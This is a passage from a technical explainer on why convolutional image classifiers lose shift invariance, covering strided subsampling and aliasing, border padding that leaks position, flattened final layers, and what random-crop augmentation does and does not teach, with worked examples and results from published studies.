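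Other downsampling layers can be split in the same way. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) notes that a convolution with stride 2 or more is equivalent to a stride-1 convolution followed by subsampling, and the same is true of average pooling. According to Zhang's count, VGG shrinks its feature maps with five max-pooling layers and MobileNetV2 with five strided convolutions. ResNet has four strided convolutions and one max-pooling layer, DenseNet uses all three types, and AlexNet has one convolution with stride 4 and three max-pooling layers. In each of these five classifiers, the strides multiply to 32.

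### Multiples of the total stride

The table also shows that a shift of two places does no harm. Write r(n) for the response at position n before subsampling and s for the stride, so that the layer's output is y(k) = r(sk). A shift of the image by Δ changes the response to r(n − Δ), and the new output is

y′(k) = r(sk − Δ).

If Δ is a multiple of the stride, say Δ = sm, this becomes r(s(k − m)) = y(k − m). The output shifts by m positions, so the layer is still equivariant to shifts by multiples of s. For any other Δ, the layer samples responses that it skipped before, and in general no shift of the original output reproduces them.

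*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives an example with a stride of 4. The signal is a row of zeros with the values 3, 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5 in the middle. The last column of the table shows the sums that global pooling would pass to the classifier, which the paper does not give.

| Shift | Values that remain | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 2 3 5 0 0 | 10 |
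| 1 | 0 0 0 5 6 5 0 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 2 1 6 0 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 3 4 4 0 0 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 2 3 5 0 | 10 |

Subsampling a signal by a factor of 4 can give four different outputs, one for each way the signal can line up with the sampling grid. A shift of 4 returns the signal to its original alignment. An image subsampled by a factor of s in each direction can line up in s ways vertically and s ways horizontally, so s² outputs are possible.

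Each further stride-2 layer doubles the shift needed for realignment. After the first such layer, one step in the feature map corresponds to two image pixels. The next layer realigns only if that map moves by an even number of steps, so the image must shift by a multiple of 4 pixels. A third layer requires a multiple of 8, a fourth 16 and a fifth 32. Counting horizontal and vertical shifts together, a network with a total stride of 32 is guaranteed to be exactly invariant to only one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss give a total stride of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, which makes it one in 3,600, although stride-2 layers alone cannot multiply to 60. Most other shifts still leave the label unchanged, but whether a particular one does depends on the weights and the image.

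Signal processing researchers knew this long before modern CNNs. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied wavelet transforms, which use filters and subsampling to split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail. They warned, "We cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling", except for shifts that are multiples of every subsampling factor in the system. They demonstrated this with a signal whose transform had a single nonzero value. When they shifted the signal by one sample, nonzero values were scattered within and across the bands.

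Alabau-Bosque and colleagues recently observed this cycle in a classifier's accuracy. They trained a simple network with one pooling size and global average pooling on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and tested it on shifted digits. With pooling windows of 2, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4, 6 and so on and dipped in between. Windows of 3 and 4 gave peaks at multiples of 3 and 4 respectively. This match between window size and period is good evidence for the mechanism. The results for their larger VGG-16 variants are harder to interpret, because bands of higher loss appeared at regular horizontal shifts but not at vertical ones. Pooling treats the two directions identically, so the stride is probably not the whole explanation there.

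### The sampling theorem and aliasing

How much damage a misaligned shift does depends on how quickly the response changes from one position to the next. Any signal is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the short waves carry the fine detail. According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, samples taken more than twice per cycle of the shortest wave determine the whole signal, including its values between the samples. With coarser sampling, different signals can produce identical samples. A layer with stride 2 therefore preserves everything in a feature map whose shortest wave is longer than 4 pixels. For a total stride of 32, the limit is 64 pixels, more than a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image.

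Waves shorter than the limit do not simply disappear. They turn up in the samples as longer waves that were never in the signal, which is the distortion called aliasing. Take a row of 12 pixels with a bright stripe at every third one:

1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0.

Subsampling the stripes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 by two leaves 1 0 0 1 0 0. If the stripes move one pixel to the right, subsampling leaves 0 0 1 0 0 1, which is the previous output moved one place to the left. Wagon wheels can seem to spin backwards on film for the same reason. Gruver and colleagues describe aliasing as a translation by the wrong amount, which can be in the opposite direction.

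The stripes moved the wrong way, but their sum stayed at 2, so global pooling would hide the error. Zhang's signal is worse. Its dense maximum, 0 1 1 1 repeated, is the sum of three parts:

- a constant, 0.75;
- a wave four positions long, with values −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0;
- a wave two positions long, with values −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25.

The shortest wave averages zero over the whole row, but subsampling keeps only the even positions, where the wave always equals −0.25, or 0.25 after a shift of one place. The wave therefore becomes a constant, and the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 without the shift and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 with it. Aliasing has let fine detail change the average that global pooling was supposed to keep stable.

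In signal processing, the standard practice is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes frequencies too high for the coarser grid to represent. Early CNNs did this weakly by using average pooling, which blurs. Zhang explains that max pooling later replaced average pooling because it performed better on recognition tasks, but max pooling offers no comparable protection.

### Shiftable responses

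Simoncelli and colleagues proposed a weaker goal than strict equivariance. They call a subsampled representation shiftable if its samples are enough to calculate the response at every position between them. The samples may change when the signal moves, but no information is lost, whichever grid is used.

*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies max pooling with a window and stride of two to the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which gives 1, 3, 5, …. Shifting the ramp by one gives 2, 4, 6, …. This is not a shifted copy of the first output, so strict equivariance fails, but averaging neighbouring values in the first output recovers the second. No fixed rule can do this for Zhang's signal. Pooling it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so any fixed rule would fill every gap with the same number, but the discarded values were 0, 1, 0, 1.

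Azulay and Weiss use this property to extend the invariance proof to networks that subsample. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and let the xᵢ be the positions that subsampling keeps. The response is shiftable if, for every x,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed function that sets how much each kept sample contributes to positions at a given distance from it. By the sampling theorem, this holds when the grid takes at least two samples per cycle of the shortest wave in r. Now add up both sides over all positions x and change the order of the sums:

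Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The inner sum Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) is the same number K for every kept position xᵢ, because changing xᵢ only reorders the values of B being added. K also does not depend on the image. The left-hand side is the sum over the full-resolution map, which a shift leaves unchanged because it only reorders the terms. The sum over the kept samples therefore cannot change either, so global pooling on the coarse grid is shift-invariant.

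Suppose a smooth response takes the values 3, 2.71, 2, 1.29, 1, 1.29, 2, 2.71 around a ring of eight positions, completing one wave centered on 2. Counting from 0, the even positions hold 3, 2, 1, 2 and the odd positions hold 2.71, 1.29, 1.29, 2.71. The two sets have no value in common, but both add up to 8.

Azulay and Weiss also explain the result in terms of detectors for parts of objects. If a detector fires only when the part lies exactly at the centre of its patch, after subsampling by two it responds to a part centred on an even pixel and misses one centred on an odd pixel. A detector that responds over a wider range of positions still has some response at the kept positions in both cases, and the sum of its responses stays constant if the response is smooth enough. They extend the argument to images whose regions move by different amounts, provided each detector's response and its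 input patch lie within a single region.

Global average pooling needs only the mean of a map to be preserved, which is a weaker condition than shiftability. Averaging non-overlapping pairs always preserves the mean, even if the map is full of detail too fine for the new grid, because each value contributes to exactly one average. Simoncelli and colleagues prove a stricter test that detects such cases. A filter followed by evenly spaced subsampling gives a shiftable representation if and only if the sum of the squared outputs stays constant under every shift of every input. When they moved a jagged signal of 64 values through all its positions, this sum varied widely in one band of a wavelet transform. Shiftability matters in a CNN because nonlinear layers come between the subsampling and the global average pooling at the end.

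### Why blurring once is not enough

Azulay and Weiss point out that in a purely linear network, blurring the input image once would be enough to prevent aliasing. The blur would remove every wave too short for the network's final grid, and no later layer would reintroduce one, because convolution can strengthen or weaken the waves in a signal but cannot create new ones. ReLU does create new waves, because cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave leaves sharp corners, which require short waves. Michaeli and colleagues note that these new waves can be arbitrarily short, so no finite increase in resolution is enough to represent them all.

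In a small example, Azulay and Weiss blur a single-spike signal with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and subsample the result by two.

| Step | Spike | Sum | Spike moved one place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blur | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| After subsampling | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After ReLU with a bias of 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

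The blur works as intended up to the third row, where the sums agree. The response then has to exceed a level set by the bias, a constant that the network learns for each filter. In one position, sampling the blurred spike gives two values of 4, which are both too low. In the other it gives a 6, which is high enough. Azulay and Weiss treat the bias as a threshold, so the 6 stays a 6. A standard layer subtracts the bias before applying ReLU, which would reduce the 6 to 1, and the sums would still differ, at 0 and 1.

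The five-weight filter only roughly removes the short waves, so Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with an ideal filter, which removes every wave too short for the new grid and keeps all others intact. After subsampling, the original spike becomes a single 1 surrounded by zeros. The shifted spike becomes a long row of values, the largest of which are two neighbours of about 0.64, flanked by values of about −0.21. Both rows add up to exactly 1, but any bias between 0.64 and 1 leaves a response to the original spike and none to the shifted one.

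A ReLU can cause aliasing even when it comes after the subsampling. Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling a map by s and then applying a series of convolutions and ReLUs gives the same numbers as applying them at full resolution, with the weights of each filter spaced s pixels apart, and subsampling only at the end. A ReLU on the coarse grid is thus equivalent to a ReLU on the fine grid followed by subsampling, with no blur in between to remove any short waves that the ReLU creates.

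The example proves that blurring cannot guarantee invariance, but it does not show how often a real network fails, which depends on the learned weights and biases. Blurring before each stride can still help considerably in practice, as the section on filtering before subsampling explains.

### Loss of equivariance with depth

If subsampling is the main cause, a CNN should be shift-equivariant up to its first subsampling step and less so after each later one. Zhang tested this in VGG13, a network with five blocks of convolutions that each end in max pooling with stride 2. He trained it on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the images, and used circular shifts and circular padding so that image borders would not affect the results. For each layer and each of the 1,024 possible shifts of a 32 × 32 image, he compared the feature map of the shifted image with the shifted feature map of the original.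 He measured the difference by cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers are proportional. He also split every pooling layer in two so that he could examine the maps before and after subsampling.

Up to and including the dense maximum in the first pooling layer, the distance was zero for every shift. Right after the first subsampling, it was zero only when both the horizontal and the vertical shift were even. Each further subsampling doubled the spacing between shifts with zero distance and increased the distance at other shifts. After the fifth, the feature map had shrunk to a single position and the spacing had reached 32 pixels, the full width of the image. The distance was then guaranteed to be zero only for a shift all the way around the image, which leaves it unchanged. Two randomly shifted copies of a test image received the same label 88.1% of the time, and accuracy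 fell from 91.6% on unshifted images to 87.4% on randomly shifted ones.

Azulay and Weiss looked for the same loss in three CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a new classifier, called a readout layer, on the features at various depths. After the one-pixel crop shift described earlier, the readouts from early layers changed their predictions less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This experiment does not isolate subsampling as the cause, because early features support only a crude classifier, which might be stable because it relies on cues such as overall colour, and deeper features have passed through more nonlinear steps as well as more strides. But the result agrees with Zhang's, which does isolate subsampling.

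Azulay and Weiss also compared feature maps by eye as an object moved down the image. In VGG16, the deepest maps were blurry, and their total response seemed to stay about the same for the chosen image. The two more modern networks had sharper responses, and some of their final maps responded to the object at one position and not at all at another, like the detector that misses every part centred on an odd pixel.

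Gruver and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to equivariance error using their Lie derivative, which also captures fractional shifts. In pretrained CNNs, much of the error came from subsampling layers and nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotations and rescaling as for shifts. This suggests that aliasing, which affects all three transformations, is a more general cause than anything specific to shifts. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the patch embedding, which is itself a convolution with a large stride.

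Michaeli and colleagues shifted 64 ImageNet images by half a pixel and compared the feature maps of ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, before and after the shift, enlarging the maps to the size of the input. The average difference was more than 50% in every layer. That figure probably overstates the effect on the classifier, because the measure divides each difference by the larger of the two values, so a tiny response that changes sign counts for more than a large one that changes by half. ConvNeXt predicted the same class after 92% of random half-pixel shifts.

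A CNN could in principle learn to avoid aliasing by using its filters to blur before each stride. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it was capable of implementing such filters. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) examined whether richer data augmentation gives networks an incentive to prevent aliasing. Performance improved mainly at low spatial frequencies, and the paper concludes that augmentation cannot prevent aliasing without changes to the architecture.

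### When subsampling makes a network more stable

Le Cun and colleagues had added subsampling partly to make their network more tolerant of movement, and it can do so. Mouton and colleagues separate two effects of a stride. It discards values, so the outputs for two shifted copies of an image may no longer match. It also reduces movement, so a 4-pixel shift in the image becomes a one-step shift after subsampling by 4. If neighbouring values in a map are nearly equal, a property they call local homogeneity, discarding some of them hardly matters, and only the reduction in movement remains. In their example, subsampling by two turns the signal 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 into 2, 3, 1, 2, and a shift of one place leaves that output unchanged.

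They tested this on small networks with three convolutional layers, varying the total stride from 1 to 8 and the width of the max-pooling windows from 2 to 5. They shifted each test image by a random amount and computed the cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the original and shifted images, which is 1 if the outputs point in the same direction. On MNIST, whose digits consist of broad uniform strokes, more subsampling gave higher similarity even with 2 × 2 windows. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, the effect of subsampling on similarity depended on the window size.

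| Pooling window | Total stride 1 | Total stride 2 | Total stride 4 | Total stride 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.630 | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.610 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.598 | 0.635 | 0.674 | 0.660 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.595 | 0.683 | 0.759 | 0.762 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.618 | 0.731 | 0.789 | 0.791 |

Mouton and colleagues found that subsampling slightly reduced stability with 2 × 2 windows. Wider windows make neighbouring values more alike, and with 5 × 5 windows a total stride of 8 raised the similarity from 0.618 to 0.791. However, wider windows also made the networks generalise less well.

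These results do not contradict the proof for stride-1 networks. If the networks had ended in global pooling, the stride-1 scores would have been close to 1, apart from border effects. Scores of about 0.6 mean that the final layers were sensitive to where in the map a feature appeared, so a stride helps these networks by making features move less in the map. A network that ends in global pooling is already unaffected by that movement, so a stride cannot make it more invariant and can only introduce aliasing.

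## How borders and the final layer reveal position

A network without strides can still respond differently to the same object in two places, because images have edges. The proof of shift invariance avoided edges by joining the ends of the image into a ring. In a photograph, a 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the picture, so the network has to fill in the missing values. These values mark the edge, and later layers can carry that information inward. The final layer can also make the output depend on position, because some designs give every position its own weights.

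### Filling in the missing pixels

A filter 2k + 1 values wide needs k extra values at each end of a row to be centered on every value in it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, compare three ways of handling this. Valid convolution skips the positions where the filter would overhang, so the map shrinks by k at each end. Same convolution adds k values at each end, which keeps the map's size. Full convolution adds 2k values at each end, so the map grows. Most CNNs use same convolution and set the added values to zero, which is called zero padding.

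The choice of padding determines how many of the filter's weights each pixel is multiplied by. With a filter three values wide, the first pixel in a row is multiplied by one weight under valid convolution, two under same convolution with zero padding, and all three under full convolution. In two dimensions, a corner pixel is multiplied by one, four or all nine of the weights in a 3×3 filter, respectively.

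The table shows the effect on the pattern 2 5 1, using the earlier filter that subtracts each value from the one to its right.

| Step | Pattern inside the row | Pattern at the left edge |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 2 5 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 5 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Response, zero padding | 2 3 −4 −1 0 0 0 0 | 3 −4 −1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After ReLU | 2 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Global average, zero padding | 0.625 | 0.375 |
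| Global average, circular padding | 0.625 | 0.625 |

When the 2 and the 5 are away from the edges of the row, the filter responds to both the rise from 0 to 2 and the rise from 2 to 5. When they are at the left edge, the response to the first rise is lost because it would fall one place to the left of the row, where the map has no position. Circular padding puts that response at the far right of the map instead, which preserves the average.

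Padded zeros can also mark the border. With its signs reversed, the filter gives 0 everywhere on a row of ones except at the last position, where it gives 1 − 0 = 1. That 1 appears wherever a bright image ends, whatever the image shows. A filter in each later layer can copy it one position further inward. Subsampling speeds this up, because after a total stride of 8, moving one position in the map covers eight pixels.

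### Reading position from a network's features

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in ordinary classifiers. They froze a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, then trained a single unpadded 3 × 3 convolution to turn the frozen feature maps into a picture that was the same for every input, such as a ramp that brightens from left to right. They scored the output by its rank correlation with the target, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the pixels and a guess scores about 0.

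On photographs, the correlation for the horizontal ramp was 0.742 with VGG-16's features and 0.933 with ResNet-152's, but only 0.012 when the same convolution was applied directly to the image. On a completely white image, the two networks' correlations rose to 0.873 and 0.994. A white image looks the same everywhere, so a network that wrapped the image around at its edges would produce the same features at every position. The position information must therefore come from how the layers treat the borders.

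Deeper layers held more position information. A read-out from VGG-16's first stage scored 0.101 and one from its fifth stage scored 0.657. When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from the trained VGG-16, the score for the whole network fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Part of that drop could come from damage to a network whose weights had adapted to the padding. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training a small five-layer network from scratch with each type of padding. Zero padding again roughly doubled the score, from 0.204 with no padding to 0.406. Circular padding had the second-highest score among the common types, 0.296, and they attribute this to the abrupt change where opposite edges of a photograph meet.

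*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) found that padding leaves a much stronger position pattern in pretrained networks than in networks with random weights, which suggests that training strengthens the pattern. In *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023), Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres compared each filter's responses along the four edges with its most extreme responses elsewhere to find individual filters that detect the border. By their criterion, 2.0% of the filters in ResNet-50, 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet were border detectors.

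Replacing the zero padding with mirrored values in ResNet-50's 81 border detectors lowered the total probability that the network gave to "drum" across the ImageNet validation images by 9% and raised that for "cheetah" by 10%. The same change to 81 randomly chosen filters had little effect on most classes. Of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 received a different label, so the border detectors affect the network's confidence but seldom change its answer on ordinary photographs.

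### Classifying by location alone

Position information in a feature map is a problem only if the classifier uses it. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with a task that a shift-invariant network cannot solve. They placed the same patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image and had a network classify which corner it was in. A single 5 × 5 filter with zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling solved the task perfectly. Like the filter in the table, a filter can do this if its response falls outside the map when the patch is at one corner and inside it when the patch is at the other.

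They then measured how far from the border this works. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each in one of two corners of a 112 × 112 black square, and added a black margin of up to 512 pixels on every side. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations with a margin of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard 224 × 224 input is within 112 pixels of an edge, so border effects can reach the whole image. BagNet-33, whose final units each have a receptive field of only 33 × 33 pixels, failed far from the border.

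Location was the only cue in these tests, but a second experiment also included a legitimate one. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the class depended on which block was on the left. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The table gives the mean accuracy on both over ten runs.

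| Convolution | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network with valid convolution had learned almost nothing but location, and the zero-padded network was not much better. Circular and full convolution made location useless, so the networks using them had to learn the order of the colours. The task is extreme because location predicted the class perfectly during training. The correlation is weaker in photographs, but the experiment shows that convolutional layers do not prevent a network from relying on location.

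### Uneven padding and blind spots

A filter with a stride greater than 1 can cover the padding on one side of an input but miss it on the other. For example, if a row of eight values has one zero added at each end, its positions run from 0 to 9. A filter three values wide with stride 2 starts at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it never reaches the zero at position 9. If the row has nine values instead, the filter reaches both zeros.

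Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mind the Pad* that the usual ImageNet input size makes padding uneven at every downsampling layer of ResNet and MobileNet. A width of 224 shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so each of the five layers receives an even width. The filters therefore cover zeros at the top and left more often than at the bottom and right, and some learned filters become visibly asymmetric. Sizes of the form 32a + 1 avoid the problem. For example, a width of 225 shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8.

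Retraining five classifiers on 225 × 225 images raised the accuracy of all five, by between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points. The images reached this size through the addition of one constant row and column, which carried no extra information. ResNet-50, for example, went from 75.65% to 76.01%.

The effect was much larger in a traffic-light detector, which had found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next. Alsallakh and colleagues gave the detector an all-zero image and found lines in its feature maps that ran parallel to the borders and moved inward with depth. The lines raised the score for "background" in a band near the top of the image. A traffic light in that band received a detection score of 7%, and moving the image up or down made the light detectable again. Padding the borders with mirrored pixels instead of zeros removed the band. After retraining, average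 precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms, rose from 49.6% to 57%, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may partly explain the earlier findings on position, because those experiments used input sizes that cause it. Uneven padding can't be the only explanation, since Kayhan and van Gemert's single-filter network had no downsampling layer and still located the patch perfectly.

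### Flattened and pooled final layers

Even if every convolutional layer were perfectly equivariant, the final layer could reintroduce position. Let r(n) be the last feature map and v(n) the weight that a class gives to position n. A network that flattens the map computes Σₙ v(n) r(n). After a shift by Δ on a ring, the score becomes

Σₙ v(n) r(n − Δ) = Σₙ v(n + Δ) r(n).

The two scores agree for every map and every shift only if v(n) is the same at all positions. In that case v factors out of the sum, and the layer is global pooling followed by multiplication by a single weight.

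Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared the two designs on 160 ImageNet classes, using a VGG-16 with fixed convolutional layers. Their baseline flattens the last maps into a dense layer. The Final variant averages each map first, which cuts the trainable parameters from 5,243,040 to 82,080. This is a factor of almost exactly 64, because the parameter counts correspond to maps with 8 × 8 positions, and for each class flattening needs 64 weights per map while pooling needs one. The Multi variant also pools the maps from earlier stages and passes all the averages to the classifier. The Flat variant gives the classifier these averages together with the flattened maps.

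The images were shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, each shift moved a window across tiled copies of the image, which amounts to a circular shift. The table gives the mean accuracy over all shifts and the mean drop from the accuracy on centred images.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64% | 9 points |
| Final | 66.4% | 6 points |
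| Multi | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Flat | 67% | 9 points |

The paper's abstract reports Final's accuracy alongside Multi's drop, so the two figures come from different models. Multi is the steadiest, but adding its drop to its mean accuracy implies about 69% on centred images, against 73% for the baseline. Final is only about one point below the baseline on centred images, so it seems the better trade-off. Flat keeps the flattened map and is no steadier than the baseline, which supports the view that flattening is a large part of the problem. The remaining drop of 5 or 6 points is unsurprising, since the strides and zero padding remain.

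Global average pooling also cannot remove position information that the filters have already detected. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last convolutional layer had one map per cell, and the average of each map was that cell's score. Accuracy was 100%, even with 49 cells. A map can learn to respond only to objects in the top-left corner, for example, so its average reveals the location. When they randomly shuffled the averages before a final dense layer, accuracy on 49 cells fell to 21.4%, because the layer no longer had information about which map each average came from.

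### Separating border effects from subsampling

Chaman and Dokmanić separated the effects of subsampling and borders by using circular padding, which keeps borders from affecting the measurement. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary subsampling and one with adaptive polyphase sampling, which removes the effect of subsampling by choosing the sampling grid from the image. They tested both with circular padding and circular shifts, then trained and tested both designs again with zero padding and crop shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives the consistency for each case.

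| Subsampling | Circular padding and shifts | Zero padding and crop shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 95.12% |

In the circular test, subsampling accounts for all of the ordinary network's failures. In the crop test, the adaptive network still changes its answer 4.88% of the time because of the borders. This figure combines the effects of padding and of pixels that the crop cuts off, and the test does not separate them.

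Kayhan and van Gemert used full convolution to remove border effects from networks that subsample. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, this raised ResNet-18's consistency under diagonal shifts from 86.43% to 88.38%. Blurring before subsampling instead raised it to 88.32%, and combining the two raised it to 90.03%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two remedies mostly fix different failures. Full convolution made a ResNet-50 15% slower to train.

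Circular padding creates the same unnatural seam as a circular shift. In the red and green task, accuracy was 16 points lower with circular padding than with full convolution, probably because each block is both to the left and to the right of the other when the image wraps around. Circular padding creates no seam in data that really do wrap around. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) uses it for physical simulations on grids with periodic boundaries.

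### When position helps

Kayhan and van Gemert argue that a classifier should use location if it truly distinguishes the classes. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and sofas usually appear low in the picture and sky at the top. But a network with little training data can pick up accidental correlations. When they trained a ResNet-50 on 50 images per ImageNet class, full convolution raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full training set, it made little difference.

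Tasks that label each pixel benefit more clearly from padding. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a segmentation network for street scenes scored 74.0% with zero padding and 69.1% with none, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6% and 63.7%. Most of this gain seems to come from having any padding at all, since mirrored padding scored 73.9% overall and 71.9% at the edge. Mirrored padding was better than zeros for recognising textures, which look much the same wherever they appear. On one dataset of ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 reached 85.0% with mirrored padding and 81.7% with zeros.

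According to Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, whether the border is useful depends on how the camera frames the scene. In retinal scans and footage from fixed security cameras, the border is a reliable reference point, while in photographs of objects taken from any angle it encourages overfitting. Information about position can also help networks that generate images. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), zero padding lets a network that builds an image from local patches match corner patches to corners and edge patches to edges.

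## What training on random crops teaches

Strides, borders and flattened maps all make a CNN's output depend on position, but training could in principle remove that dependence. Developers train most image classifiers on randomly altered copies of each photograph, a practice called data augmentation. The standard alteration is a crop of random size at a random place. The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested were all trained this way, but they still changed their answers after one-pixel shifts.

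### Random resized cropping, step by step

The usual method is called random resized crop, or Inception crop after the network it was developed for. *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) describes the version in the PyTorch library.

1. Draw the crop's share of the image area at random, with every value between a lower limit (8% by default) and 100% equally likely.
2. Draw its aspect ratio, width divided by height, between 3/4 and 4/3.
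3. Calculate the width as √(area × ratio) and the height as √(area / ratio). If the crop does not fit inside the image, start again, and after ten failures take a central crop.
4. Place the crop at random, with every position inside the image equally likely.
5. Resize the crop to the network's input size, usually 224 × 224.

In a 500 × 400 pixel photograph, a square crop covering 25% of the area is about 224 pixels wide, so it reaches the network at its original scale. A square crop covering 8% is about 126 pixels wide, and resizing enlarges its contents 1.8 times.

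The standard TensorFlow version differs only in drawing the crop's height uniformly instead of its area, which makes small crops more common. Chou reports that the function had stayed essentially unchanged for nine years and that the discrepancy had gone unnoticed. With a lower limit of 5% and 30 epochs (passes through the training images), a small vision transformer reached 65.55% on ImageNet with the TensorFlow crops and 67.35% with PyTorch's. After 300 epochs the two were level.

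A random crop also differs from a shift because it discards part of the picture. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that no inverse transformation can recover the discarded region, so equivariance is not well defined for crops. Its method does not use cropping in the part of each training batch that teaches equivariance. Cropping can still teach invariance, because every crop of an otter photograph keeps the label "otter".

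Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*) separated the effects of moving and resizing by training ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet with one component of random cropping at a time.

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size (no augmentation) | 63.49% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.84% |
| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.93% |
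| Random shift of up to 30%, then central crop | 69.14% |
| Random shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | 70.05% |

Shifting alone recovers 5.65 of the 6.56 points that random resized cropping adds. A gain this large would be surprising if convolution already made the network insensitive to shifts. But a 30% shift also cuts off part of the image, and some of the gain may come from the variety this adds to the training images.

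Bouchacourt and colleagues measured how far a network's features move when its input shifts, relative to the distance between the features of unrelated images. Training made both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer much more stable under shifts, and the transformer ended slightly more stable. Adding augmentation improved this stability only a little. They conclude that invariance comes mainly from the photographs themselves, so the variation those photographs contain is important.

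### The photographer's bias

Azulay and Weiss argue that random crops of the training images contain too little information to teach a network shift invariance in general. The training loss counts errors only on the training images and their crops, so a network can reach zero loss if its output is stable under small shifts of those images and similar ones, even if it changes erratically under small shifts of other images.

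How much this matters depends on how narrow the training set is. People tend to centre their subject and photograph it from a typical distance, which is called photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" category and plotted their positions and spacing. Almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. Across ImageNet's categories, they found a strong bias in the position and size of objects.

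Random resized cropping widens this range in one direction only. It fills the network's input with part of a photograph, so it can make a terrier larger than it is in the full picture but never smaller. This fits the black-canvas test described earlier, in which Azulay and Weiss found the networks much less stable on photographs shrunk well below the usual input size.

They also tested the explanation without a canvas, using 1,000 ordinary validation images. For each image, they found the ten most similar training images, based on the features just before ResNet-50's classifier, and used the average similarity to measure how typical the image was. A one-pixel crop shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Three different networks gave similar curves, as one would expect if their shared training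 set were responsible.

Unusual images are also harder to classify, and uncertain answers change more easily. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence in its answer predicted how stable the other networks would be on the same image, but typicality predicted it better. So uncertainty probably explains only part of the effect.

In a final experiment, Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with images randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, or with images randomly enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation reduced one-pixel failures mainly for the kind of image it had produced during training. They saw no sign that either augmentation had made the networks robust to shifts in general.

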